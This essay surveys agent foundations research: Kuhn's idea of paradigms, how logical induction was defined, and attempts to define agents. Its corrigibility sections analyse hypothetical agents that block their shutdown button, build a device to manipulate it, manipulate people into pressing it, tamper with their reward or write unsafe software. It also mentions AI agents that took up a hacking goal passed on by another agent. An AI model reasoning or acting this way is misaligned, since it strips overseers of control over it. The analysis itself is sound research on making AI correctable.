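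Most of Kuhn's examples are experimental sciences. He set aside mathematics and astronomy because their first firm paradigms date from prehistory. He evidently thought mathematics could have paradigms, but he didn't describe how a new branch of mathematics gets its first one.

Alex Altair and Elizabeth discussed what "paradigm" means in an online dialogue while planning a project on the history of chaos theory. Altair thought agent foundations was more like mathematics than science, which made it unclear what having a paradigm would mean. If a paradigm is a set of methods that people agree will solve problems, a mathematical field can have one. But mathematicians, unlike scientists, often can't check whether a solution predicts what happens. Elizabeth had been using the word for a single solution to problems that had seemed unrelated, such as Newton's explanation of both a falling apple and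 the Moon's orbit.

Altair expects a paradigm for agents to arrive when someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it recognises that it is right. His example is Alan Turing. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians had an intuitive idea of an "effective method", a calculation that someone could carry out by following fixed steps, and they proposed several definitions of it. Turing described a simple imaginary machine that follows such steps. Other mathematicians found his description convincing, and they also proved that the competing definitions covered either the same calculations or only some of them. None of them was trying to predict the result of an experiment. When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations had yet reduced anyone's confusion, Altair said it had not.

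He also admitted that people can feel that their confusion has gone when their beliefs make no sense, which is a serious weakness in a test that relies on recognition. Turing's case had better evidence, because people who started from different places turned out to have defined the same thing. Agent foundations has no comparable evidence yet, and its approaches can even lead to different answers about which road the robot should take.

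Altair returned to the problem in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, published on LessWrong in August 2025. He argues that agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it without experiments on physical systems, but they still have to work out which mathematical objects to study. One reader replied that choosing those objects is rather like science, with thought experiments in place of laboratory ones. Thought experiments are quick and need few resources, and researchers can run them on things that nobody has built. The reader then rejected several existing models of agents and proposed a new one, as Kuhn would expect in a field without a paradigm.

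A mathematical field can have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, since an exemplar is a solved problem and doesn't have to be an experiment. But a mathematical paradigm would provide only part of what people want from AI safety. Computer scientists could agree on Turing's definition of computability before anyone had built a modern computer, but engineers who want to know whether a network is dangerous need a definition they can apply to it.

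### What the label assumes

Kuhn could call early electrical research "pre-paradigm" because he knew that a paradigm had followed, which nobody working in the 1730s could have known. A pre-paradigm period can also be very long, as in optics, which had no generally accepted view of the nature of light from antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century. Kuhn even found it surprising that the disagreements of a young science ever largely disappear.

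Social scientists adopted the label long before AI researchers did. Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), quotes a social scientist who wrote in 1967 that his field was in a "pre-paradigm" stage. Kuhn left it open whether parts of social science had acquired paradigms at all. Feyerabend complained that some social scientists read Kuhn as telling them to limit criticism, choose one theory, and make students work within it. Kuhn did write, in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (edited by Imre Lakatos and Alan Musgrave), that readers should take his account as both description and prescription. But Franklin's theory of electricity won because it explained the Leyden jar, and a theory simply chosen by a committee would not have had that advantage.

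Calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" is a forecast that it will get a paradigm, and people who use the term should have some reason for making that forecast. The forecast also makes failure hard to interpret. In *Bunk in AF*, a post in the LessWrong series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 imagines two people who agree that a lot of work in the field is worthless. Alice thinks failed attempts are almost inevitable before a paradigm, and is pleased that people are trying. Bob thinks the failures show there is no real field. Fernand0 holds that only these two positions make sense, because agent foundations is either possible as a non-empirical subject or not really a subject.

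That choice is too stark, because a theory might cover some kinds of agent and not others, or be possible but arrive too late to help with AI. The example does show how the label can excuse slow progress, since Alice could keep saying the same thing for fifty years. The label can also be unfair to the field. One LessWrong commenter worried that outsiders hear it as an admission that people are just sitting around being confused.

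The field's age is weak evidence of whether it is still pre-paradigmatic. MIRI's 2014 agenda is nearly twelve years old, and the electricians moved to a common paradigm sometime between 1740 and 1780. A more useful test is whether any school has produced something that its rivals have to explain, as the fluid school of electricians did before its view prevailed. Lakatos similarly judged a research programme by whether its changes lead to new discoveries. Outsiders may find either test difficult to apply. Arb Research, for example, says that its yearly review tries to include early, hard-to-read work but mostly captures work that someone could already write up as a paper.

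### Solving known problems or making new starts

Researchers who want a paradigm have to decide whether to concentrate on problems they already recognise or to encourage more people to begin independently. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott favoured a wide range of starting points. Ammann argued that every approach leaves out some details, and that nobody knows in advance which details of agency are safe to ignore. Several approaches to the same phenomenon can correct one another. Gietelink Oldenziel compared the task to venture capital, where investors make many specific bets and expect most to fail. He thinks much scientific progress comes from small groups that spend years building expertise outsiders can't easily assess.

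Gietelink Oldenziel also worried that many talented young people in alignment waste their energy reinventing the wheel. Matt MacDermott suggested reversing the usual mentoring arrangement. A junior researcher who has read widely about alignment would work for an established academic in, say, information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. The academic would bring methods that had worked in other fields, and the junior researcher could point out mistakes that alignment researchers already know about, such as assuming that a trained system's goal must be whatever its training rewarded.

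One reader objected that the three had discussed mentoring and grants but hardly any technical problems. The reader argued that a field gets a paradigm when people with many viewpoints develop a sense of which problems are important, try many approaches, and find one that solves a good number of those problems. The reader thought it needlessly helpless to look for people with completely new ideas without having a view about which problems matter. One of the three agreed in a reply.

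The reader is closer to Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms win by doing better than their competitors on a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. But Kuhn's history also gives some support to the other side. The fluid theorists tried to bottle electricity because they thought it was a fluid, a view most electricians didn't share. If everyone had agreed too early that attraction was the basic phenomenon, the Leyden jar might have come much later. Variety helps a field find solutions, but researchers need common problems to tell which solutions are good. Ammann's proposal allows for both, since she wanted breadth in methods and assumptions but a narrow set of leading questions.

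Agent foundations already seems to have plenty of variety, so agreement on particular problems is probably scarcer. The reader offered some candidates. One was to find a mathematical model of agents that keeps the good properties of logical inductors, MIRI's idealised reasoners under logical uncertainty, while meeting further conditions. Another was to define a goal with limited scope. People often have such goals, as when someone wants a cup of tea but doesn't want to secure the world's tea supply. An AI system that had only such goals might be easier to correct. But the reader couldn't yet state precisely what such a definition would have to achieve.

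## Turning an informal idea into a definition: logical induction and corrigibility

Researchers who want an exact definition usually begin by listing desiderata, the conditions that a good definition should meet. They test candidate definitions against these conditions and find out which conditions conflict. If this goes well, they state a single criterion, prove that something meets it, and work out what else follows. MIRI's researchers completed all of these steps for logical uncertainty but only some of them for corrigibility, and other researchers are still proposing ways to finish that work.

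### Probabilities for unproved statements

Logical uncertainty was one of the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who doesn't know the digit can work it out just by thinking for longer.

Probability theory rules out doubt about the digit, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

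It wasn't clear what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desirable properties from several decades of work by philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists. For example, a computer should be able to calculate the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner's beliefs should become logically consistent given unlimited time. Of the statements it calls 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent should turn out to be true. It should expect its beliefs to become more accurate. Nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against it.

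Some of these conditions are too easy to meet by themselves. A reasoner could give every statement a probability of 0 and raise a statement's probability to 1 when someone proved it. It would end up certain of every theorem, but its beliefs would be useless before the proofs were found.

Other conditions conflict with each other. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty as the examples it has seen grow to cover every case. No computable method can satisfy this condition and also become fully consistent in the limit. A candidate that Marcus Hutter and others published in 2013 met Gaifman's condition, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer could approximate that candidate.

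The condition about betting goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it to justify probability theory. They showed that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a reasoner with limited time can't avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner does can always win. Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had asked for a weaker condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by also limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

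### Prices and traders

In logical induction, a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices of these shares, so if it gives a statement a probability of 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 75 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a "deductive process", such as a program that searches for proofs, slowly releases theorems.

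A trader is a program that buys and sells based on the prices. It must produce its strategy for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

To value a trader's holdings on a given day, consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to statements that the theorems released so far don't rule out. Each assignment gives the holdings a value. In symbols, if the trader's trades are T₁, T₂ and so on, its value under an assignment W on day *n* is

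W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T<sub>*n*</sub>)

The trader exploits the prices if these values, across all days and all assignments still possible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process releases a proof, the trader risks a limited amount. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so the prices fail the criterion.

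A trader can also profit without knowing whether a statement is true. Suppose nobody can prove either of two statements, but there is a proof that at least one of them is true. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can spend $5 on ten shares of each, and these must be worth at least $10. Traders can therefore correct an inconsistency in the reasoner's beliefs even if they know nothing else about the subject.

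A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false at 50 cents or above, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they would want to trade at every price. Continuous orders ensure that there is a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell.

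### Why logical inductors exist

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the criterion can be met. They proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing a program that sets the prices.

The program begins with the easier problem of setting prices against a single trader with a known strategy. It could raise the price of anything the trader would buy and lower the price of anything the trader would sell. Since the trader's orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true. A computer may only be able to find these prices approximately, so the program lets the trader gain up to 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, which adds up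 to at most $1 in total.

The program then combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, giving less weight to those further down its list. It also gives each trader a budget, so that one trader's endless losses can't cancel out another's gains.

A small case shows how this produces a price. Suppose there are only two traders and one statement. At a price of *p* dollars, one trader orders 0.9 − *p* shares and the other orders 0.3 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, their combined order is

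½(0.9 − *p*) + ¼(0.3 − *p*) = 0.525 − 0.75*p*

This is zero when *p* is 0.70. At 70 cents, one trader buys a tenth of a share and the other sells a tenth, so the program publishes a probability of 0.70.

If any efficiently computable trader could exploit the program's prices, the combined trader could too. But the program sets its prices so that the combined trader can't exploit them, so no efficiently computable trader can.

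### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their program to meet only two of the 17 desiderata, that it should be computable and that no efficient trader should be able to exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow. In most of the proofs, they suppose that the prices lack some good property and describe a trader who could get rich as a result.

Convergence is the simplest example. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time and never having more than 40 cents at risk. The price must therefore converge.

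Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits of π to illustrate how a logical inductor handles a question it can't yet answer. They choose the positions of the digits with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that, in its usual version, the first three terms of their sequence are 3, 7 and 61 and the fourth is far too long to write out. Statement *n* is that the digit of π in the position given by term *n* is a 7. A program can write down each statement quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find the digit.

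Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing these statements at 6 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buy a share in a later statement. If about one digit in ten is a 7, then after 1,000 shares the trader will have paid $60 and received about $100. The profit grows without limit, although the trader never has more than one unsettled share. If the reasoner prices the statements at 15 cents, a trader can sell shares instead and make about 5 cents on each. Only a price of 10 cents leaves no such opportunity, so the price of statement *n* on day *n* must approach that value as *n* grows. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of that statement moves towards $0 or $1.

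This argument assumes that no efficient trader can pick out statements in which a 7 is unusually common or rare. If one could, the prices would have to reflect that pattern too.

Calibration follows from similar reasoning, with a qualification. If the reasoner prices statements near 80 cents infinitely often, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. But the proportion may never converge. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a single unpredictable digit determining whether the statements in each block are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each statement, but a billion in a row may be true. The theorem then guarantees only that the proportion of true statements keeps returning to about the right value.

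Logical inductors also trust their own later beliefs. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for a statement, conditional on its later considering the statement more than 95 per cent likely, is at least 95 per cent. This solves only part of Vingean reflection, the problem in MIRI's 2014 agenda of how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor, because the later reasoner is the same program with more time to think, and because the theorem concerns its beliefs and not its goals.

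Self-reference usually causes trouble for reasoners of this kind. A logical inductor prices the statement "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents" closer and closer to 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents the price will fall on.

So many properties follow from this one condition that Garrabrant and colleagues saw it as evidence that the condition captures part of what good reasoning is. Wentworth looks for this sort of mutual support in a true name, and it is better evidence than a feeling of recognition. However, the ten properties came from a list the researchers already had, and all concern the same idealised setting.

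### What the guarantees leave out

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the result and described the algorithm as computable but inefficient. The algorithm's inventors called its running time "abysmal". They compared the algorithm to Solomonoff's idealised learner, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods that combine the advice of many experts.

Almost all of the guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone set all its prices to zero on day 23, or changed them on any finite number of days. So nobody could show whether a program was a logical inductor by examining only its prices, however long they watched. There is also no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor's beliefs will take to become reliable, so an engineer who had to act on its beliefs on a particular day would have no guarantee about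 them.

The algorithm also doesn't select which statements to work on. It assigns probabilities to statements of every kind, whereas someone designing a bridge needs to concentrate on the few calculations that affect it. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the algorithm fails Gaifman's desideratum and the ones about efficiency and helping with decisions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, calls logical induction a partial solution.

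Researchers still use the definition as a starting point. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers AI agents that can read one another's programs before deciding whether to cooperate. An agent might look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but it may have to act before finding one. Logical induction gives a precise account of how confident the agent should be, without a proof, that the other will cooperate.

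### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts with a broad idea of corrigibility. A corrigible system would accept correction and shutdown, and it wouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it would make sure that any new agents it built were corrigible too.

Agents that maximise expected utility have a reason to resist being shut down or having their goals changed. With almost any goal, an agent will achieve more of it by continuing to run, and less if someone replaces the goal with a different one.

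Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious remedies. The first is to penalise the agent for deceiving people. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways that didn't meet their definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn from people. But an agent told to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve, might investigate which drugs satisfy people most and resist anyone who tried to stop it from administering them.

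They therefore studied a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function under which the agent would:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press the button itself, or cause anyone else to press it;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

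In the model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes another action. The programmers have written a utility function for normal work, U<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U<sub>S</sub>. The simplest plan is to use U<sub>N</sub> if the programmers don't press the button and U<sub>S</sub> if they do.

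The trouble is that the agent will compare the value of shutting down with the value of its normal work. Suppose normal work is worth 10, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can block the button, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone gives the agent an average of 7, so it blocks the button. If shutting down is worth 14, leaving the button alone gives an average of 12, and the agent would do better to make sure that somebody presses it. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it. The agent lacks a reason to interfere only if shutting down is worth about 10.

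*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that an agent that maximises expected utility will try to influence any event that affects how much utility it can get, and shutdown is just one example.

### Utility indifference

Setting the value of shutdown to 10 works in this example, but the value of normal work changes with circumstances. If the agent won the lottery, it would have more to lose from shutdown and would start to resist it. Soares and colleagues needed a way to keep the two values equal.

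They adapted an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong had imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A sufficiently intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. In Soares and colleagues' version, if *a* is the agent's first action, its utility is

U = U<sub>N</sub>, if nobody presses the button

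U = U<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*), if somebody does

where

*f*(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

The extra term *f*(*a*) adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from U<sub>S</sub>.

Suppose U<sub>S</sub> gives the agent 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If normal work is worth 10, *f* is 10 − 1 = 9. When somebody presses the button, the agent gets 1 + 9 = 10 for shutting down and 0 + 9 = 9 for carrying on, so it shuts down. Before that, it expects 10 whether or not anybody presses the button. Blocking the button would reduce the value of its work to 9, so it leaves the button alone.

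This meets the first desideratum, and it also means that the agent would never accept even a slightly worse result at its task to change the chance that the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues found that the agent could still manipulate the button.

Suppose the agent is about to watch a coin toss, and U<sub>N</sub> gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of normal work, given that the button is not pressed, is 10. The formula also gives the agent 10 if the button is pressed. The agent therefore expects 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so it builds the arm.

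The arm makes all the bad results happen in cases where the formula compensates the agent for them, without changing how the coin lands. This violates the third desideratum. The agent can violate the second in the same way, because it would want to remove an arm that someone else had built to press the button on heads.

The fourth desideratum fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. A version that ignores shutdown commands is worth 10 in normal use, and a version that obeys them is worth 9.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. If U<sub>S</sub> gives the agent −1,000 for leaving machinery running after a press, the agent should have a strong reason to write the safer version. But *f* then becomes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which cancels the penalty. The agent expects 10 from the dangerous software and 9.99 from the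 safe software, so it chooses the dangerous one.

Soares and colleagues thought they might be able to fix the coin problem by changing how the agent reasons about what would have happened if no one had pressed the button. The machinery problem seemed harder to them, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed also makes it indifferent to everything that matters only after a press.

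The problem also revealed a tension in their list, because making sure that every new machine obeys shutdown commands takes time and effort the agent could have spent on its normal goal. The list doesn't specify how much the agent should give up. "As much as necessary" is a poor answer, since the agent might spend enormous resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

Even the word "shutdown" turned out to be unclear. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people if it let go of its machinery at once. If it had to dismantle everything it had built, parts of it would have to keep running for days.

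### Later attempts

Researchers have since changed either the list of desiderata or the kind of agent that has to meet it.

Researchers have been most willing to drop the ban on the agent causing its own shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent learned how to escape human control and reach its off-button, it would shut itself down, which would also alert people to what it could do. The obvious danger, which Soares and colleagues described, is that an agent unable to reach the button would manipulate people into pressing it. The proposal's defenders think this danger is less serious than it looks.

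*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the same condition, but on the grounds that an agent that realises it is about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to shut it down. It also replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and requires obedience only in specified circumstances, since people might want something else in other circumstances. These changes seem sensible, but much of the difficulty then lies in specifying the circumstances.

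The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), keeps the ban on causing a shutdown but leaves out the condition about building other agents. He sees the problem as more one of engineering than of philosophy, and proposes to solve it with an agent that has incomplete preferences. For example, someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer law.

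Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. A delivery robot that was going to shut down at noon would rather deliver six parcels by then than five. But it would have no preference between shutting down at noon and in the evening, even if it could deliver more parcels by the evening. So it would have no reason to use resources to hasten or delay shutdown. Thornley needs further conditions to extend this to an agent that doesn't know when shutdown will come. He also has to answer people who think the coherence theorems show that a rational agent's preferences must be complete.

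Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason to change the agent and not just its reward. Nayebi considers agents that maximise a single reward summed over time, with later rewards counting for less. He supposes that the agent can shut down, after which it always gets 0, or tamper with its reward so that it always gets more than twice the highest normal amount. If the highest normal reward is 1 and each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, honest work is worth at most 10 in total, while tampering is worth more than 18. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across every environment of the type he considers. The result doesn't rule out a reward that works in some particular environment, especially one in which the agent can't tamper with anything.

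His own proposal uses five separate scores in a strict order of priority. The agent must first defer to people, then preserve their access to the off-switch, then tell the truth, then avoid large side effects, and only then do its task. Putting the task last is meant to preserve the safety conditions. It also specifies how much work the agent should sacrifice for safety, though a strict order has to avoid the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

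*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) stays closest to the original list. It describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept changes. It claims that this method meets every condition except the one about building other agents, for which it offers an extension. It also discusses two conditions that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt added in 2023: people should know enough to ask for a shutdown when it would help, and the shutdown itself should do no harm. Whether the agent meets these two conditions depends on the original goal, which is a weakness because people mainly want a shutdown button in case that goal is wrong.

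These proposals are hard to rank because they don't all try to solve the same problem. A change that improves a proposal by one list of requirements can make it fail another.

### Why logical induction was easier

Garrabrant and colleagues started from a successful theory, probability theory, which already described an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. They could keep the Dutch book argument, which already explained why the laws of probability were the right ones, and weaken one assumption. Soares and colleagues also started from a successful theory, expected utility maximisation, but it was the source of their problem, and every solution had to work against an incentive that the theory predicts.

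Most of the desiderata for logical induction also turned out to follow from a single condition, that efficient traders can't exploit the prices. Nobody has found a condition on the shutdown list that implies most of the others, and utility indifference shows how meeting some of the conditions can undermine another. There may be a unifying condition that nobody has thought of yet. Before 2016, it wasn't obvious that resistance to efficient traders would imply calibration and self-trust.

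Proofs also gave logical induction a standard of success that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. A trader's bet on a digit of π wins or loses when the deductive process settles the digit. The shutdown problem has no such standard, because people have to decide what counts as manipulation, or as a safe way to stop work on a half-finished building.

Perhaps the most important difference is that researchers required much less of logical induction, which is part of the reason it has a finished definition and corrigibility doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to understand good reasoning, not to build a reasoner, so they could abandon Gaifman's condition and accept a program that nobody would ever run, with beliefs that could be badly wrong for any finite number of days. But an agent that obeyed its shutdown button only after a finite number of refusals would be useless, since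 the first refusal might be the one that mattered.

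## Rival definitions of an agent, tried on the same cases

Soares and colleagues knew that their system with a shutdown button was an agent because they had written its utility function. Nobody writes a utility function for a trained network, so researchers need a definition of an agent to determine which systems qualify. They have proposed several conflicting definitions.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) treats the concept as fairly uncontroversial and uses a weak definition, under which an agent can have any goal and bacteria count as agents. In 1995, however, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained that nobody could produce a definition that everyone accepted, according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). They described a weak kind of agency, which involves acting independently,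 dealing with other agents, responding to events and taking the initiative, and a stronger kind that adds knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations.

Five cases show how the exact definitions differ. A thermostat turns on a heater whenever a room is colder than 20 °C. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. A cap keeps the water in a bottle. A chess engine searches possible continuations and plays the move that leads to the best position it can find. A language model with tools, such as a web browser, is told to book a flight and keeps working until it has booked one. Most people would probably call the last two agents of some sort and find it absurd to call the ball or the cap one. The thermostat is the traditional borderline case.

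### Maximising expected utility

The textbook agent, like the delivery robot, maximises expected utility. If it has to make a series of choices, it picks the best policy, or rule for acting:

π* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[*u*(τ)]

Here τ is a complete history of what happens and *u*(τ) is its utility. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the histories the agent's world-model predicts if the agent follows policy π.

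John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic reason for describing agents like this. In Levine's summary, their theorem covers anyone who can compare any two lotteries and whose preferences meet three further conditions: they don't go round in a circle, they don't suddenly reverse when the probabilities change slightly, and they stay the same when both lotteries are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Such a person behaves exactly as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Breaking the conditions can cost money. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and three pence less.

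The theorem starts from preferences, but an inspector sees only behaviour, and any behaviour maximises some utility function. Whatever the system is, it perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system acts as it actually does and 0 to every other history. A function that assigns 0 to every history also works, because no policy can do better than any other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that this second function is a classic result in research on inferring goals from behaviour. They add that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 °C, looks like a device whose goal is 20 °C.

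By this definition all five cases are agents, and so is everything else, so the word "agent" excludes nothing. This is the emptiness problem.

An observer who allows any utility function finds agents everywhere. The observer can avoid this by limiting the permitted functions in advance, for example to simple ones. The claim that a chess engine maximises its chance of winning could then be false, and strictly speaking it is, because no engine can examine every continuation of a game. An observer who insists on perfect pursuit of a sensible goal will therefore find hardly any agents.

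### When a goal is the better explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested asking whether it is useful to treat a system as an agent. To take what he calls the intentional stance is to predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what the system is for (the design stance).

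Physics predicts the ball's whole path, whereas assuming that it wants to reach the bottom doesn't even predict its speed. The design stance is enough to predict what the bottle cap will do. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact that could support the intentional stance. A chess player who knows that the engine wants to win can predict, without reading its code, that it will take an undefended queen.

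Levine thinks the stance is becoming more useful for language models with tools. When one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. His harder example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent, so a human operator's goals would not have explained their behaviour.

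But usefulness depends on who is predicting. A physicist with unlimited computing power could predict the chess engine's moves from its circuits without considering its goals.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals, gives each a weight, and works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each. If *M*<sub>g</sub> is the weighted average for the goals and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the weighted average for the devices, and the observer starts out undecided, then

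P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

Suppose a robot on a grid, which can move in four directions, takes six steps north. The observer has a list of 16 goals and four devices, each of which always tries to move in one particular direction. The best goal and the best device both give every step a probability of 0.9. Counting only those two,

*M*<sub>g</sub> = 1/16 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.033

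*M*<sub>d</sub> = 1/4 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.133

The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.033 / 0.166, or about 0.20. Both explanations fit equally well, but "always go north" is one of only four devices, while the goal is one of 16. The result depends heavily on what the observer compares the agent with. If the only alternative were a robot that moved at random, with a probability of 0.25 for each step, *M*<sub>d</sub> would be 0.25<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.0002, and the probability of an agent would be about 0.99.

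Suppose a wall now blocks the way, so that the only shortest route to one of the goals is two steps north, one east and three more north. If the robot takes that route, each step still has a probability of 0.9 under that goal. Under the "always north" device, the eastward step has only a third of the remaining 0.1, or about 0.033. *M*<sub>d</sub> falls to about 0.005, and the probability that the robot is an agent rises from 0.20 to 0.87.

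An observer who considered more devices might have listed 16, one for each combination of a usual direction and a direction to take when blocked. One of them, "go north, but go east if blocked", fits the detour as well as the goal does. With 16 goals and 16 devices, the probability falls back to 0.5 for the same behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. The devices they considered could react to what was in front of them and to their own last move, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps on a route that needed only 36. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the method rated it almost certainly a device. In one run it headed for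 one balloon, then switched to another. The method classified it as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise rated a device more likely.

In the general version of the method, the observer gives simpler goals more weight, as AIXI does with simpler environments, so a complicated goal invented to fit one history gets very little weight. But an observer with unlimited computing time could describe any agent as a device containing a planning program, which would lengthen the description by no more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, which strengthens the distinction between agents and devices but makes it depend on the observer's resources.

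The paper treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near 20 °C" are about equally simple. A stone is a device. The paper counts the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an agent, because it plays well even without looking ahead and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than the network's long list of numbers. By the same reasoning, the chess engine is an agent, and the language model probably is too.

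### Steering towards a target

Other definitions concern what a system does to the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how unlikely it is that an outcome at least as good would have come about by itself. In bits, that is

−log<sub>2</sub> P(an outcome at least as good)

If a player moving at random would beat a grandmaster once in a million games, an engine that beats that grandmaster has shown about 20 bits of optimisation.

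This measure requires somebody to have identified the agent already, since "good" means good by that agent's preferences. It also depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened "by itself". A ball at the lowest of 1,024 possible places in a valley scores 10 bits, but it scores 0 if the baseline includes gravity, because the ball would have rolled there anyway.

One obvious baseline is what would happen without the system. By this test, a system is optimising for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were scrambled at random. The AI researcher Daniel Filan objected in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a bottle cap passes this test, because the water would spill without it, even though the cap isn't trying to do anything.

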